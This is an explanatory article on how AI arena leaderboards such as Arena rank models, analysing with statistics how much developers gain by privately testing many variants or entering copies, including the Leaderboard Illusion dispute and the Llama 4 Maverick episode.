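# Can a developer win an AI arena leaderboard by entering many copies of its model?

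## How does an arena leaderboard choose a winner, and what counts as a copy?

An arena leaderboard is a website's ranking of AI models, based on many votes that each pick the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. The most prominent belongs to Arena, which launched in 2023 and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard, which covers everyday chat, ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Other leaderboards rank models on tasks such as web development, image generation and search.

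A developer (the company or group that enters models) can have many entries on one leaderboard. Each entry's score depends partly on luck, because votes are limited and voters disagree. More entries give the developer more chances at a lucky score, so it might take first place without having a better model. Voting and tournament theorists have studied similar tricks for decades and found rules that prevent some of them. Whether those rules would help an arena depends on how it turns votes into ranks.

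### From one vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt in the site's battle mode, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the models were still anonymous when the visitor voted. The site draws a new pair of models after every vote.

Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats with a single model. Arena had begun to turn a tenth of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same developer had handled the earlier conversation. Arena added terms to its statistical fit to account for both biases. It also filters out votes where an answer revealed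 the model's identity, and votes from users whose voting patterns look anomalous.

Publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle. When the chances are unequal, Arena reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased, according to its published rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before it joins the leaderboard.

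The votes then go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry one quality number and derives every win probability from the difference between two such numbers. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, a study of developers who enter copies, write it in the standard form. If entries A and B have qualities a and b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

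Adding the same amount to every quality changes none of these probabilities, so only the gaps carry meaning.

Arena cannot observe a and b directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the quality numbers that make the actual votes most probable. If there are only two entries and A wins 520 of 1,000 battles, the best-fitting gap between a and b is the one that gives A a 52% chance of winning. With hundreds of entries, a computer adjusts all the numbers together until each entry's expected wins, given the opponents it met, match its actual wins. An entry that wins half its battles against strong opponents therefore ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents.

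News reports often call the result an Elo score, after the rating system in chess, but the two methods use the data differently. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) distinguishes an online score, which changes after each game and never settles, from a batch score, which uses all the data at once and converges on the true value, if there is one. Arena's leaderboard uses a batch score, so more votes reduce the effect of luck.

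What Arena keeps from chess is the scale. Multiply each quality number by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), add a constant, and a gap of d points means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 14-point lead wins about 52 battles in 100. Dividing 14 by 400 gives 0.035, and 10 to the power −0.035 is 0.923. Adding 1 gives 1.923, and 1 divided by 1.923 is 0.52. A lead of 100 points would mean 64 wins in 100.

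### How sure the scores are

Sampling noise is the error in an estimated score that comes from having a limited number of votes. Arena reports its likely size as a 95% confidence interval, a plus-or-minus figure beside each score. Intervals computed this way should contain the true score about 95 times in 100. LMArena has released the code that computes the scores and intervals.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. For an entry that mostly faces opponents of its own strength, the half-width is about 680 points divided by the square root of the vote count, according to a textbook approximation. That gives ±22 points at the 1,000-vote minimum and ±7 at 10,000. The approximation fits small boards well. In a December 2025 category table from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), an entry with 1,111 votes had an interval of ±21,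 and the first-place entry, with only 179 votes, had ±47.

### The top of the board in November 2026

The scores below come from Arena's page for 22 November 2026. The intervals and vote counts, which that page omits, come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table of Arena data published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The table covers 23 to 29 November, when the top ten scores were the same. The word in brackets after each name is the reasoning setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

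| Rank | Entry | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 | ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 | ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 | ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 | ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,277 |
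| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,030 |

Three developers hold all of the top ten places. First and third place are 15 points apart, which implies a win rate of about 52% for the leader. Places 7 to 10 are within 2 points of each other, and a 2-point lead implies a win rate of 50.3%. The gaps are also small further down the ranking. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues put the first-ranked model's win rate against the twentieth at 58%. By late November, the scores implied a 56% win rate for the leader against the 22nd entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had 1,488 points.

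Arena's main rank column ignores this uncertainty and sorts entries by score, with no ties. The rank spread beside it accounts for the uncertainty by showing the best and worst rank each entry could have, given every entry's interval. Arena defines an entry's best rank as one plus the number of entries whose whole interval lies above its own. Under this rule, using the table's rounded figures, the three Google entries and Muse Wonder could each rank first, though Muse Wonder qualifies by a single point. Fable 5.2, in eighth place, could rank as high as third.

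Early scores also change. Neon scored 1,518 on 18 November, just after Arena listed it, and 1,512 four days later. A six-point shift is ordinary for an entry with about 5,600 votes, and it is nearly as large as the gap between first and second place. On the category board for software and IT services, that gap was one point.

### Why first place is worth more than a good average

Arena's page opens with a card that names the leader and its margin over second place. Press coverage also focuses on the leader. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Google had taken the top three places and described the autumn as a series of changes in first place: Claude Opus 5.5 on 27 September, Argon four days later, and Carbon on 29 October.

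Hays and colleagues cite consumers, investors and technology companies that treat arena rankings as a credible signal of quality, and they build their theory on that. In their model, a developer gains only when one of its entries comes first on some board it cares about. The average of its entries doesn't matter, so a weak extra entry does it little harm. This assumption is a simplification, since second place surely has some value, but it explains why OpenAI entered its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although they were plainly weaker than its flagship. They could still lead among open-weight models.

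Prediction markets apply the same logic to bets on the leaderboard. Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events, pays one dollar under its *TOPMODEL* terms if a named model tops the leaderboard at a set time. An older Kalshi contract covered a whole organisation and paid if any of its models ranked first on any day before a deadline. Polymarket, a rival exchange, still offers contracts by company. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), from a site that also carries betting promotions, explains that Polymarket's Google contract pays if any eligible Google model finishes first, so Neon's arrival gave Google another way to win. Both exchanges settle these contracts using a version of the text leaderboard without style control, which is Arena's correction for how answers are presented.

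The sums are modest by industry standards. The two exchanges' November markets had drawn about $1.95 million by 24 November, while Polymarket's market for December 2025 reached $36 million. In *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, Raab (2025) put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August 2025. The winnings go to traders rather than developers, so these markets are better evidence of what the public watches than of what motivates developers.

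### Copies, near-copies and variants

A variant is any version of a model that a developer enters, whether or not it differs from the others. A copy, or clone, is an entry with exactly the same quality as another entry from the same developer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two have the same quality number, so each is equally likely to win a battle between them. A near-copy differs slightly, such as a second checkpoint (saved state) from the same training run.

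Arena's board has examples close to each of these. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appears twice, at ranks 252 and 255, as near-copies that store the model's weights in different number formats. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,503 with the High reasoning setting and 1,496 without it, and Opus 4.7 scores 1,501 and 1,494. The labels in each pair differ only in that setting. A buyer has some reason to want both entries on the board, since the median task with Opus 4.6 costs seven cents on High and six without it.

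None of this is cheating. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses several identities to gain influence. On an arena, that would mean a developer entering several copies of a model to rank higher. Those entries could look just like the innocent ones above, so Hays and colleagues assume that the platform cannot tell which entries are distinct models. Even the labels don't reliably show whether two entries are the same. IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Neon (High) with 5,555 votes in the week to 22 November, and a week later listed Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) as a new entry with 5,611. The vote counts suggest that this was one entry with a changed label, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

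A developer can use many variants to get a high rank in two ways. The first is to test them privately on Arena under codenames, which Arena's rules permit, and release only the one with the highest measured score. The public then sees a single entry, which the developer may have chosen because of a lucky score. The second is to put several entries on the public board at once. Each has its own votes and sampling noise, and the developer needs only one of them to rank first. New votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant can correct a lucky score from private testing. They are less effective against luck among several public entries, because they also add new noise to every entry's score.

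A voting rule is independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate does not change whether that candidate's group, or a given rival, wins. Proofs that a rule has this property assume that every voter ranks all the candidates and places the copies next to each other. There are comparable results for tournaments in which players enter under several names, and these often assume that who would beat whom is already known. An arena has neither complete ballots nor settled match results. Hays and colleagues report that each entry on Arena typically has thousands to tens of thousands of votes, but any one pair of entries has only tens to hundreds. Two copies of one model can also finish several places apart. Do the guarantees for elections and tournaments hold under these conditions?

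## How much does a developer gain by testing variants privately and releasing the best?

Testing N variants privately and releasing only the best is called best-of-N selection. Its use on Arena became a public dispute in spring 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper's simulation suggested that such testing could raise a score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena, which runs the platform, put the gain at about 11 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025). Much of the difference arises because the two sides count different things as a gain.

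### What the audit found

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose Command and Aya models compete on Arena. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's own entries. In late 2024, its Aya Expanse model seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models. The team asked Arena about this and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

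The audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about 2 million battles. Arena's published data leave out private variants, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, their script ran 5,864 battles and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It recorded each answer with the model's codename on the site, such as kronus or unicorn-engine-1. The script voted only for ties, and Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the search should have barely affected the rankings.

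On the main text leaderboard, the team traced 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Cohere had four, which it had submitted for the study. Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic labs had none. On the vision leaderboard, where prompts include images, Meta had 16 more, making 43 in total. The team could not identify the makers of 14 other private models.

Models don't always identify their maker correctly. LMArena's experimental routers, which pass prompts to other companies' models, mostly identified themselves as ChatGPT. The team had ten or more answers for 17 of Meta's 27 variants, but four or fewer for each of the seven called unicorn-engine. The paper dates all 27 variants to March 2025, but its sampling table shows two of them on the site in February.

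The counts could also be too low. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, while the audit lists six. Arena's count covers several more weeks, which may explain the difference.

Singh and colleagues suspect that developers were already testing variants privately before the period their sample covers. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model regained first place for the company a day later. They consider this pace implausible without parallel testing. The sequence is some evidence of it, but a developer with two finished models could produce the same sequence.

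### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had customised to suit human voters. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to update its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future". The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* connects this result to private testing. Without naming Meta, it describes a developer that tested 27 variants and then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

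The episode does not show how much Meta gained from having 27 variants to choose from. Meta has the scores of the other 26, and without them nobody can calculate how far the chosen variant stood above the rest. A score for a model that the public cannot use would also mislead people even if the developer had tested only one variant.

### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues therefore ran their own test with two pairs of Cohere's image-reading models. For the first pair, they submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B twice in March 2025 without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a 95% interval of about ±21. Four other models ranked between them.

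Arena correctly objected that the intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling noise. Intervals of this width imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the gap between them, so two identical entries would finish at least 17 points apart roughly one time in four.

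The 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer can still gain from it by discarding the 1,052 score and publishing the 1,069.

The second pair was two different checkpoints of Aya-Vision-32B. Both were final-round candidates by Cohere's internal measures, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,059 (about ±20) and 1,097 (about ±27), with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so it is a poor explanation. The size of the true difference is much less certain, since the data fit anything from about 4 to 72 points. One pair is also weak evidence of how far variants usually differ.

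### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests two identical models and publishes the higher score. Each measured score is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The published score is too low only if both scores are, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten identical models, that chance drops to 1 in 1,024, so the published score is almost certain to be too high.

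To find the average excess, let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The best of N independent scores is at most x only if every one of them is, so its probability is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so high values are more likely for the best score than for a single one. The average excess is the area between the two curves:

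E[best of N] − E[one score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Singh and colleagues prove that the best score among several variants is higher on average than a single variant's score, provided there are at least two variants and the scores vary at all. If the variants are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the average excess is 0.56 standard errors for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly because the best score so far gets harder to beat with each extra variant.

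Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which matches the earlier interval formula. At 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. The table shows the resulting average excess, in points, for equally good variants that each get the same number of votes.

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
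|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

No ordinary user would notice a 14-point difference, but 14 extra points would have moved the tenth-placed entry in late November 2026 up to third. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites another example of how little separates the leaders, in which removing 0.003% of Arena's votes changed the top-ranked model.

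On Arena, each variant meets its own voters and prompts, so even 27 identical copies get 27 separate chances at a lucky score. On a fixed test, where every model answers the same questions, identical copies that give the same answers get the same score, so a developer gains nothing by testing several and picking the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much related variants gain on fixed tests. In its scenarios, 27 variants call for the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are.

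### Is the gain 11 points or 100?

The 50-to-100-point range comes from a simulation in which a developer tests up to 50 models from a family with an average score of 1,200 and the highest score is recorded. The second version of the paper by Singh and colleagues reports the result inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note from Arena's side of the dispute, attributes a third result to the paper, 100 points from 20 variants. The abstract of the conference version and the slides Singh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS don't resolve the discrepancy, because neither gives a number of points.

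According to the note, the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve, and its result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose for that curve. The second version of the paper describes a fuller procedure, with simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, but the objection about the spread still applies.

In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, 50 identical submissions produced a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes each.

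The arithmetic above gives 14 points for the same case. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 because it multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for 50 variants (2.80, when the exact multiplier is 2.25). Arena's 11 points would correspond to a standard error of about 5 rather than 6.3. All three calculations put the benefit of testing 50 equal variants between 10 and 20 points.

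Arena's choice of 3,000 votes favours its case, though. Arena says it had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The average gain from 50 equal variants is 17 points at 2,000 votes and 25 points at 1,000, the minimum in Arena's current rules.

Noise alone cannot produce gains of 50 or 100 points at these vote counts, so the variants' true scores must differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 26 points in their true scores, which means that two variants picked at random differ by 29 points on average. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which means an average difference of 73.

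The first case is plausible for variants with different training, since the two Aya-Vision-32B checkpoints differ by 38 points. Nothing in the paper's experiments supports the second case. Even the first case looks high for closely related entries, since Claude Opus 4.6 with and without its High setting differs by only 7 points.

### Quality, taste and luck

When variants differ, the winner is usually both better and luckier than average. If the true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation T, the expected gain is the same multiplier as before times √(T² + SE²), where SE is the standard error. A share T² / (T² + SE²) of that gain is real and would remain with more votes, while the rest is luck. The next table shows this split in points for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

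| Spread of true scores (T) | Total gain | Confirmed by more votes | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The larger the gain, the smaller the share of it that comes from luck. This explains most of the dispute. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and point out that it never vanishes when variants differ, however many votes come in. Arena says that the bias goes to zero, which is true of the part that comes from luck. The gain that remains with unlimited votes reflects a difference that voters consistently notice, so "bias" is a misleading word for it.

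Arena goes further and argues in its technical note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues partly agree that this is useful. They write that developers often finish training with several candidates of similar quality, each good at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one to release. They object that only some developers get to make this informed choice.

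Suppose developer B's variants are on average 10 points better than developer A's, and each developer's variants have a spread of 10 points. B submits one variant without testing, while A tests 27 and releases the best. On average, A's entry scores 24 points above the average of A's variants and 14 points above B's entry. After more votes have removed the luck from the scores, A still leads by 7 points. The leaderboard then correctly ranks A's released model above B's, and a buyer should prefer it. But it would be wrong to conclude that A is better at training models, because B would have won if it had also tested 27 variants.

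It therefore matters which developers can test privately. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as the platform has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. The audit found no academic lab testing variants privately. Singh and colleagues infer that only certain developers knew about the option, but their counts would look the same if the others knew about it and had no variants worth testing.

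Even when votes confirm a gain, the model may only be better suited to Arena's voters rather than better in general. According to Singh and colleagues, those voters lean towards software developers, and prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. When the team trained models on Arena data, the models scored higher on a test built from Arena prompts but not on a general-knowledge test. A developer can also tailor its entry to Arena's voters without any training, by keeping whichever variant has the tone they like.

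Arena sees little harm in this. It argued, in a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That is a fair answer for a developer building a chat product for a similar audience, but it is less convincing for someone choosing a model to analyse contracts.

Nobody has measured how much of a typical best-of-N gain comes from matching Arena voters' taste. That would require comparing the released variant with the discarded ones on tasks outside Arena, and only the developers have the discarded ones.

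### How Arena's rules changed

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured certain developers. Arena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier text had not made this clear.

The reply also proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 further votes. A developer could have avoided the label and still got most of the gain, because ten equal variants already bring about 10 of the 14 points that 50 would bring. It could also have tested more models while staying under the threshold by testing them in batches.

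The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all developers to test several variants, but it did not include the provisional mark. On 18 September 2025, Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases, however many variants the developer tried. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", meaning votes cast after its release, but Arena does not specify how many.

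A separate rule covers mismatches between the tested and released models, which caused trouble with Maverick. Developers can list a model on Arena up to two weeks before they release it elsewhere. In that case, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of 30 April 2026) requires them to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the right model.

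The policy in force in autumn 2026 keeps these rules and still sets no fixed cap on variants. Arena lets each developer test several, "subject to our system's constraints". A developer can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time, and Arena reports the variant's results only to that developer. Neither the developer nor Arena can stop testing a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

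The rules do limit the total amount of private testing. Every battle must include at least one public model, so private variants never face each other, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published cap on private variants, for example three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores, but Arena has adopted neither.

### What fresh votes do to the luck

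If a developer tests 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be 14 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release don't have this bias because they weren't used to choose the variant. How much they correct the published score depends on whether Arena adds them to the old votes or replaces the old votes with them.

If Arena pools the two sets and counts every vote equally, the remaining excess is

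original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

If Arena combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the excess from luck remains, or 8.6 points. If it uses only the fresh votes, the average excess drops to zero immediately, but the confidence interval is wider because the score is based on fewer votes.

| Fresh votes | Excess if pooled with 3,000 old votes | Excess using fresh votes alone | 95% interval using fresh votes alone |
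|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.6 | 0 | ±15 |
| 3,000 | 7.1 | 0 | ±12 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 0 | ±7 |
| 27,000 | 1.4 | 0 | ±4 |

Whether it is better to discard the old votes depends on how many variants the developer tested, which Arena knows because it runs the tests. With 2,000 fresh votes and 50 equal variants, the typical error, counting both bias and noise, is about 9 points for the pooled score and 8 for the fresh one. With 10 variants, it is 7 points for the pooled score and 8 for the fresh one.

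Arena's policy doesn't specify which method it uses, but two details suggest that it pools votes from before and after release. The preliminary tag exists because a model's first public score can be based on votes from before its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena also said the bias shrinks towards zero as new data accumulates. That fits a pooled score, since a score from fresh votes alone wouldn't have this bias in the first place.

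Arena can drop old votes at its discretion. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including vision and search, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. It gave no reason. The model had joined most of those boards on 10 June, so the change removed weeks of votes cast after it was listed, along with any cast before. Arena recorded this as a change to one model's scores, not as a general rule.

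If Arena does pool votes, luck would still have inflated the score by more than the 7 points that separated first and second place in November 2026, even after the 2,000 fresh votes in Arena's original proposal. This luck matters most in the first days after a release, when fresh votes are scarcest and press coverage is heaviest. Careful readers can take the preliminary tag as a warning during that time, but the tag does not lower the score.

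### More variants also bring more data

Each private variant receives prompts from Arena's users. A developer that hosts its own model gets every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on another company's servers has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

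New models also appeared more often than established ones at the time. On 31 January 2025, two private Google variants, enigma and goblin, took part in up to 88 of the 152 battles that the audit's script sampled. Battles with private variants leave fewer for public models, so competitors wait longer for their scores to stabilize. In April 2026, Arena's policy still included wording about extra appearances for new and leading public models. Arena had removed that wording by autumn, but it can still adjust how often models appear.

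The prompts are useful because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, and about 9% in nearly the same form. A developer with many variants sees more of these recurring prompts and can prepare its next model for them. Arena reduced this advantage in July 2025 by strengthening a filter that limits the number of votes kept on the most common prompts. The filter removes about 10% of all votes.

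Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. A developer keeps that data even if it withdraws the variant, and new votes on the released model don't offset any advantage the developer gains from the data.

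## Do identical copies help when every entry is public?

Fresh votes can correct a lucky score from private testing, but a developer that puts several copies on the public board doesn't have to choose one. All of them collect votes, and readers notice the one with the highest score. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hays and colleagues found that an extra copy helps a model that has a real but uncertain chance of first place. The benefit can be large when votes are scarce, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

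### The model

In the model, each developer has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. The site then collects the same number of votes, s, on every pair of entries, so with m entries, each one gets s × (m − 1) votes. Arena's text board of 22 November 2026 had 9.24 million votes and 427 entries, which form 90,951 pairs, so it averaged about 102 votes per pair. The software and IT category averaged 34.

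The votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the site ranks entries by their fitted scores, as Arena does. This setup favours the present system because each entry has the same quality for all voters. Unlimited votes would therefore produce the correct ranking, and copies can gain only from sampling noise. Earlier proofs that copies can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking relied on voters with different tastes.

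A board here can be any group of models that some buyers choose from, such as those below a certain price. Copies of a model always belong to the same boards because they share the same size, price and licence. Each developer divides a total weight of 1 among the boards it cares about, for example 0.7 for the overall board and 0.3 for the ranking of open-weight models. Its payoff is the combined weight of the boards it tops.

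### The lottery-ticket effect

Each copy is scored on its own votes, so its score has its own sampling noise. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. On its own, this effect can only help the developer, because adding an entry never lowers the developer's highest score.

Suppose a rival's model is truly 5 points better, and every score has a standard error of 2.5 points, which requires about 19,000 votes per entry. The gap between two measured scores then has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.54 points. The weaker model finishes ahead only if chance shifts the gap in its favor by more than 5 points, or 5 / 3.54 = 1.41 standard errors, which happens 8% of the time.

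Now the weaker developer enters five copies. Five separate 8% chances would give it a 34% chance of finishing ahead, but the chances are not separate, because all five copies face the same rival score. If the rival is lucky, all five will probably lose. The right calculation assumes that the six scores have independent, normally distributed errors. It takes one possible error for the rival, finds the chance that all five copies fall short, and averages over every error the rival could have:

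P(at least one copy finishes ahead) = 1 − ∫ φ(y) Φ(y + 2)^5 dy

Here y is the rival's error, measured in standard errors, and 2 is the true gap in the same unit. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The chance is 24%, three times that of a single entry. The next table gives the results for other numbers of copies and votes.

| Copies of the weaker model | 4,800 votes per entry | 19,000 votes per entry | 77,000 votes per entry |
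|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 37% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 55% | 24% | 1% |

With 4,800 votes per entry, five copies of the worse model beat the better one more often than not. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the board with fewer than 4,800 votes. With 77,000 votes per entry, copying gives almost no advantage against a 5-point gap.

The errors are not perfectly independent, because a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together and the copies also battle each other. With hundreds of opponents, though, any one pairing has little influence on a score.

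### The new-competitor effect

An extra copy also changes the other entries' scores, because the site collects new votes between the copy and every existing entry and then fits all the scores again. A rival may do unusually well or badly in those battles, so this new-competitor effect can raise or lower the developer's chance of winning. Some of the battles are between the developer's own entries, so a win for one of its entries is a loss for another.

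On a large board the effect should be small. If 427 entries have equal numbers of votes, one more opponent gives each of them only about 0.2% more data. Hays and colleagues set a formal limit in Lemma C.1, which compares the scores of the original m entries before and after a newcomer joins. The lemma covers any convex event, a class that includes "this entry has the highest score". The probability of such an event changes by at most

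C/√m + C_m/√s

where C is a constant and C_m depends on the number of entries. The term C/√m limits how far a newcomer can change the noise in the existing scores if that noise is exactly normal. The term C_m/√s allows for the error in treating it as normal.

The paper's main text gives this limit as order 1/√s, which makes it look stronger than it is because it omits C_m. In the appendix, C_m grows in proportion to m^(3/4), so if the number of entries doubles, the site needs 2.8 times as many votes per pair to keep that term from growing. For Arena's November board, m^(3/4)/√s is about 9, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Unless the unknown constant that multiplies this value is small, the lemma gives no useful limit for a board of that size, so the evidence has to come from simulations.

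### When another copy pays

Hays and colleagues define an (ε, δ)-competitive model to pick out the cases where copying helps. A model qualifies if there is a set of boards, worth at least ε to the developer in total, on each of which two conditions hold:

- The model has at least a δ chance of coming first.
- There is at least a δ chance that none of the developer's entries comes first.

Theorem 3.2 applies to any fixed ε and δ above zero. If the number of votes per pair and the number of entries both exceed certain thresholds, a developer raises its expected payoff by entering one more copy of any (ε, δ)-competitive model. This holds whatever the rivals enter and however many copies the developer already has.

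Extra copies barely help a model that is far behind its rival, and they don't help one that is already certain to win. With the same 2.5-point standard errors, a model 15 points behind has less than one chance in 10,000 of finishing ahead, even with five copies.

The lottery-ticket effect outweighs the new-competitor effect on large boards because fixing ε and δ keeps its benefit above some minimum, while the new-competitor effect shrinks towards zero. The theorem needs many votes, even though luck matters most with few, because δ refers to the chance of winning at the actual number of votes. As votes accumulate, a model 5 points behind loses its chance of winning and is no longer competitive, so the theorem then applies only to models almost level with the leader.

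The proof puts the lottery-ticket gain at εδ² or more, which is too high. It relies on the claim in Lemma D.1 that the copy and one of the developer's original entries are no more likely to both beat every rival than if the two events were independent.

A simple case contradicts the lemma. Suppose a developer and one rival have equally good models, far ahead of everyone else's, and the developer adds a copy. The original and the copy each beat the rival half the time, so the lemma implies that both beat it at most a quarter of the time. But by symmetry the rival comes last of the three a third of the time. The copy therefore raises the developer's chance of first place from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.17. If the proof were correct, it would guarantee a gain of almost 0.25. The proof doesn't account for the fact that both entries face the same rival score. This is also why five copies win 24%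 of the time in the earlier example, not 34%.

The theorem's conclusion probably still holds, but with a smaller gain. A model with at least a δ chance of winning cannot be many standard errors behind the score it has to beat. When the original falls short, the copy still has some minimum chance of reaching that score because of its own noise. This argument assumes the noise is roughly normal and independent between entries, which is reasonable for a large board with many votes.

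### Copies on simulated boards

Hays and colleagues simulated the effect of adding copies at realistic vote counts, using Arena's largest boards as of 1 January 2026. They treated every listed model as distinct and its published score as its true quality. For each model, they added one to five copies, generated random votes for every pair using the board's average number of votes per pair, and fitted the scores again. They then compared the best rank among the copies with the model's rank when it had no copies.

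Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The largest gains, averaging about eight places for some models, came on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn (longer conversations) boards, which all had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the overall text board, which had more votes per pair. Each further copy added more places, but slightly fewer than the one before.

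The best and worst models gained almost nothing, partly because scores are further apart at both ends of the board. The best models also had little room to rise, since a model that never falls below third place can gain at most two places.

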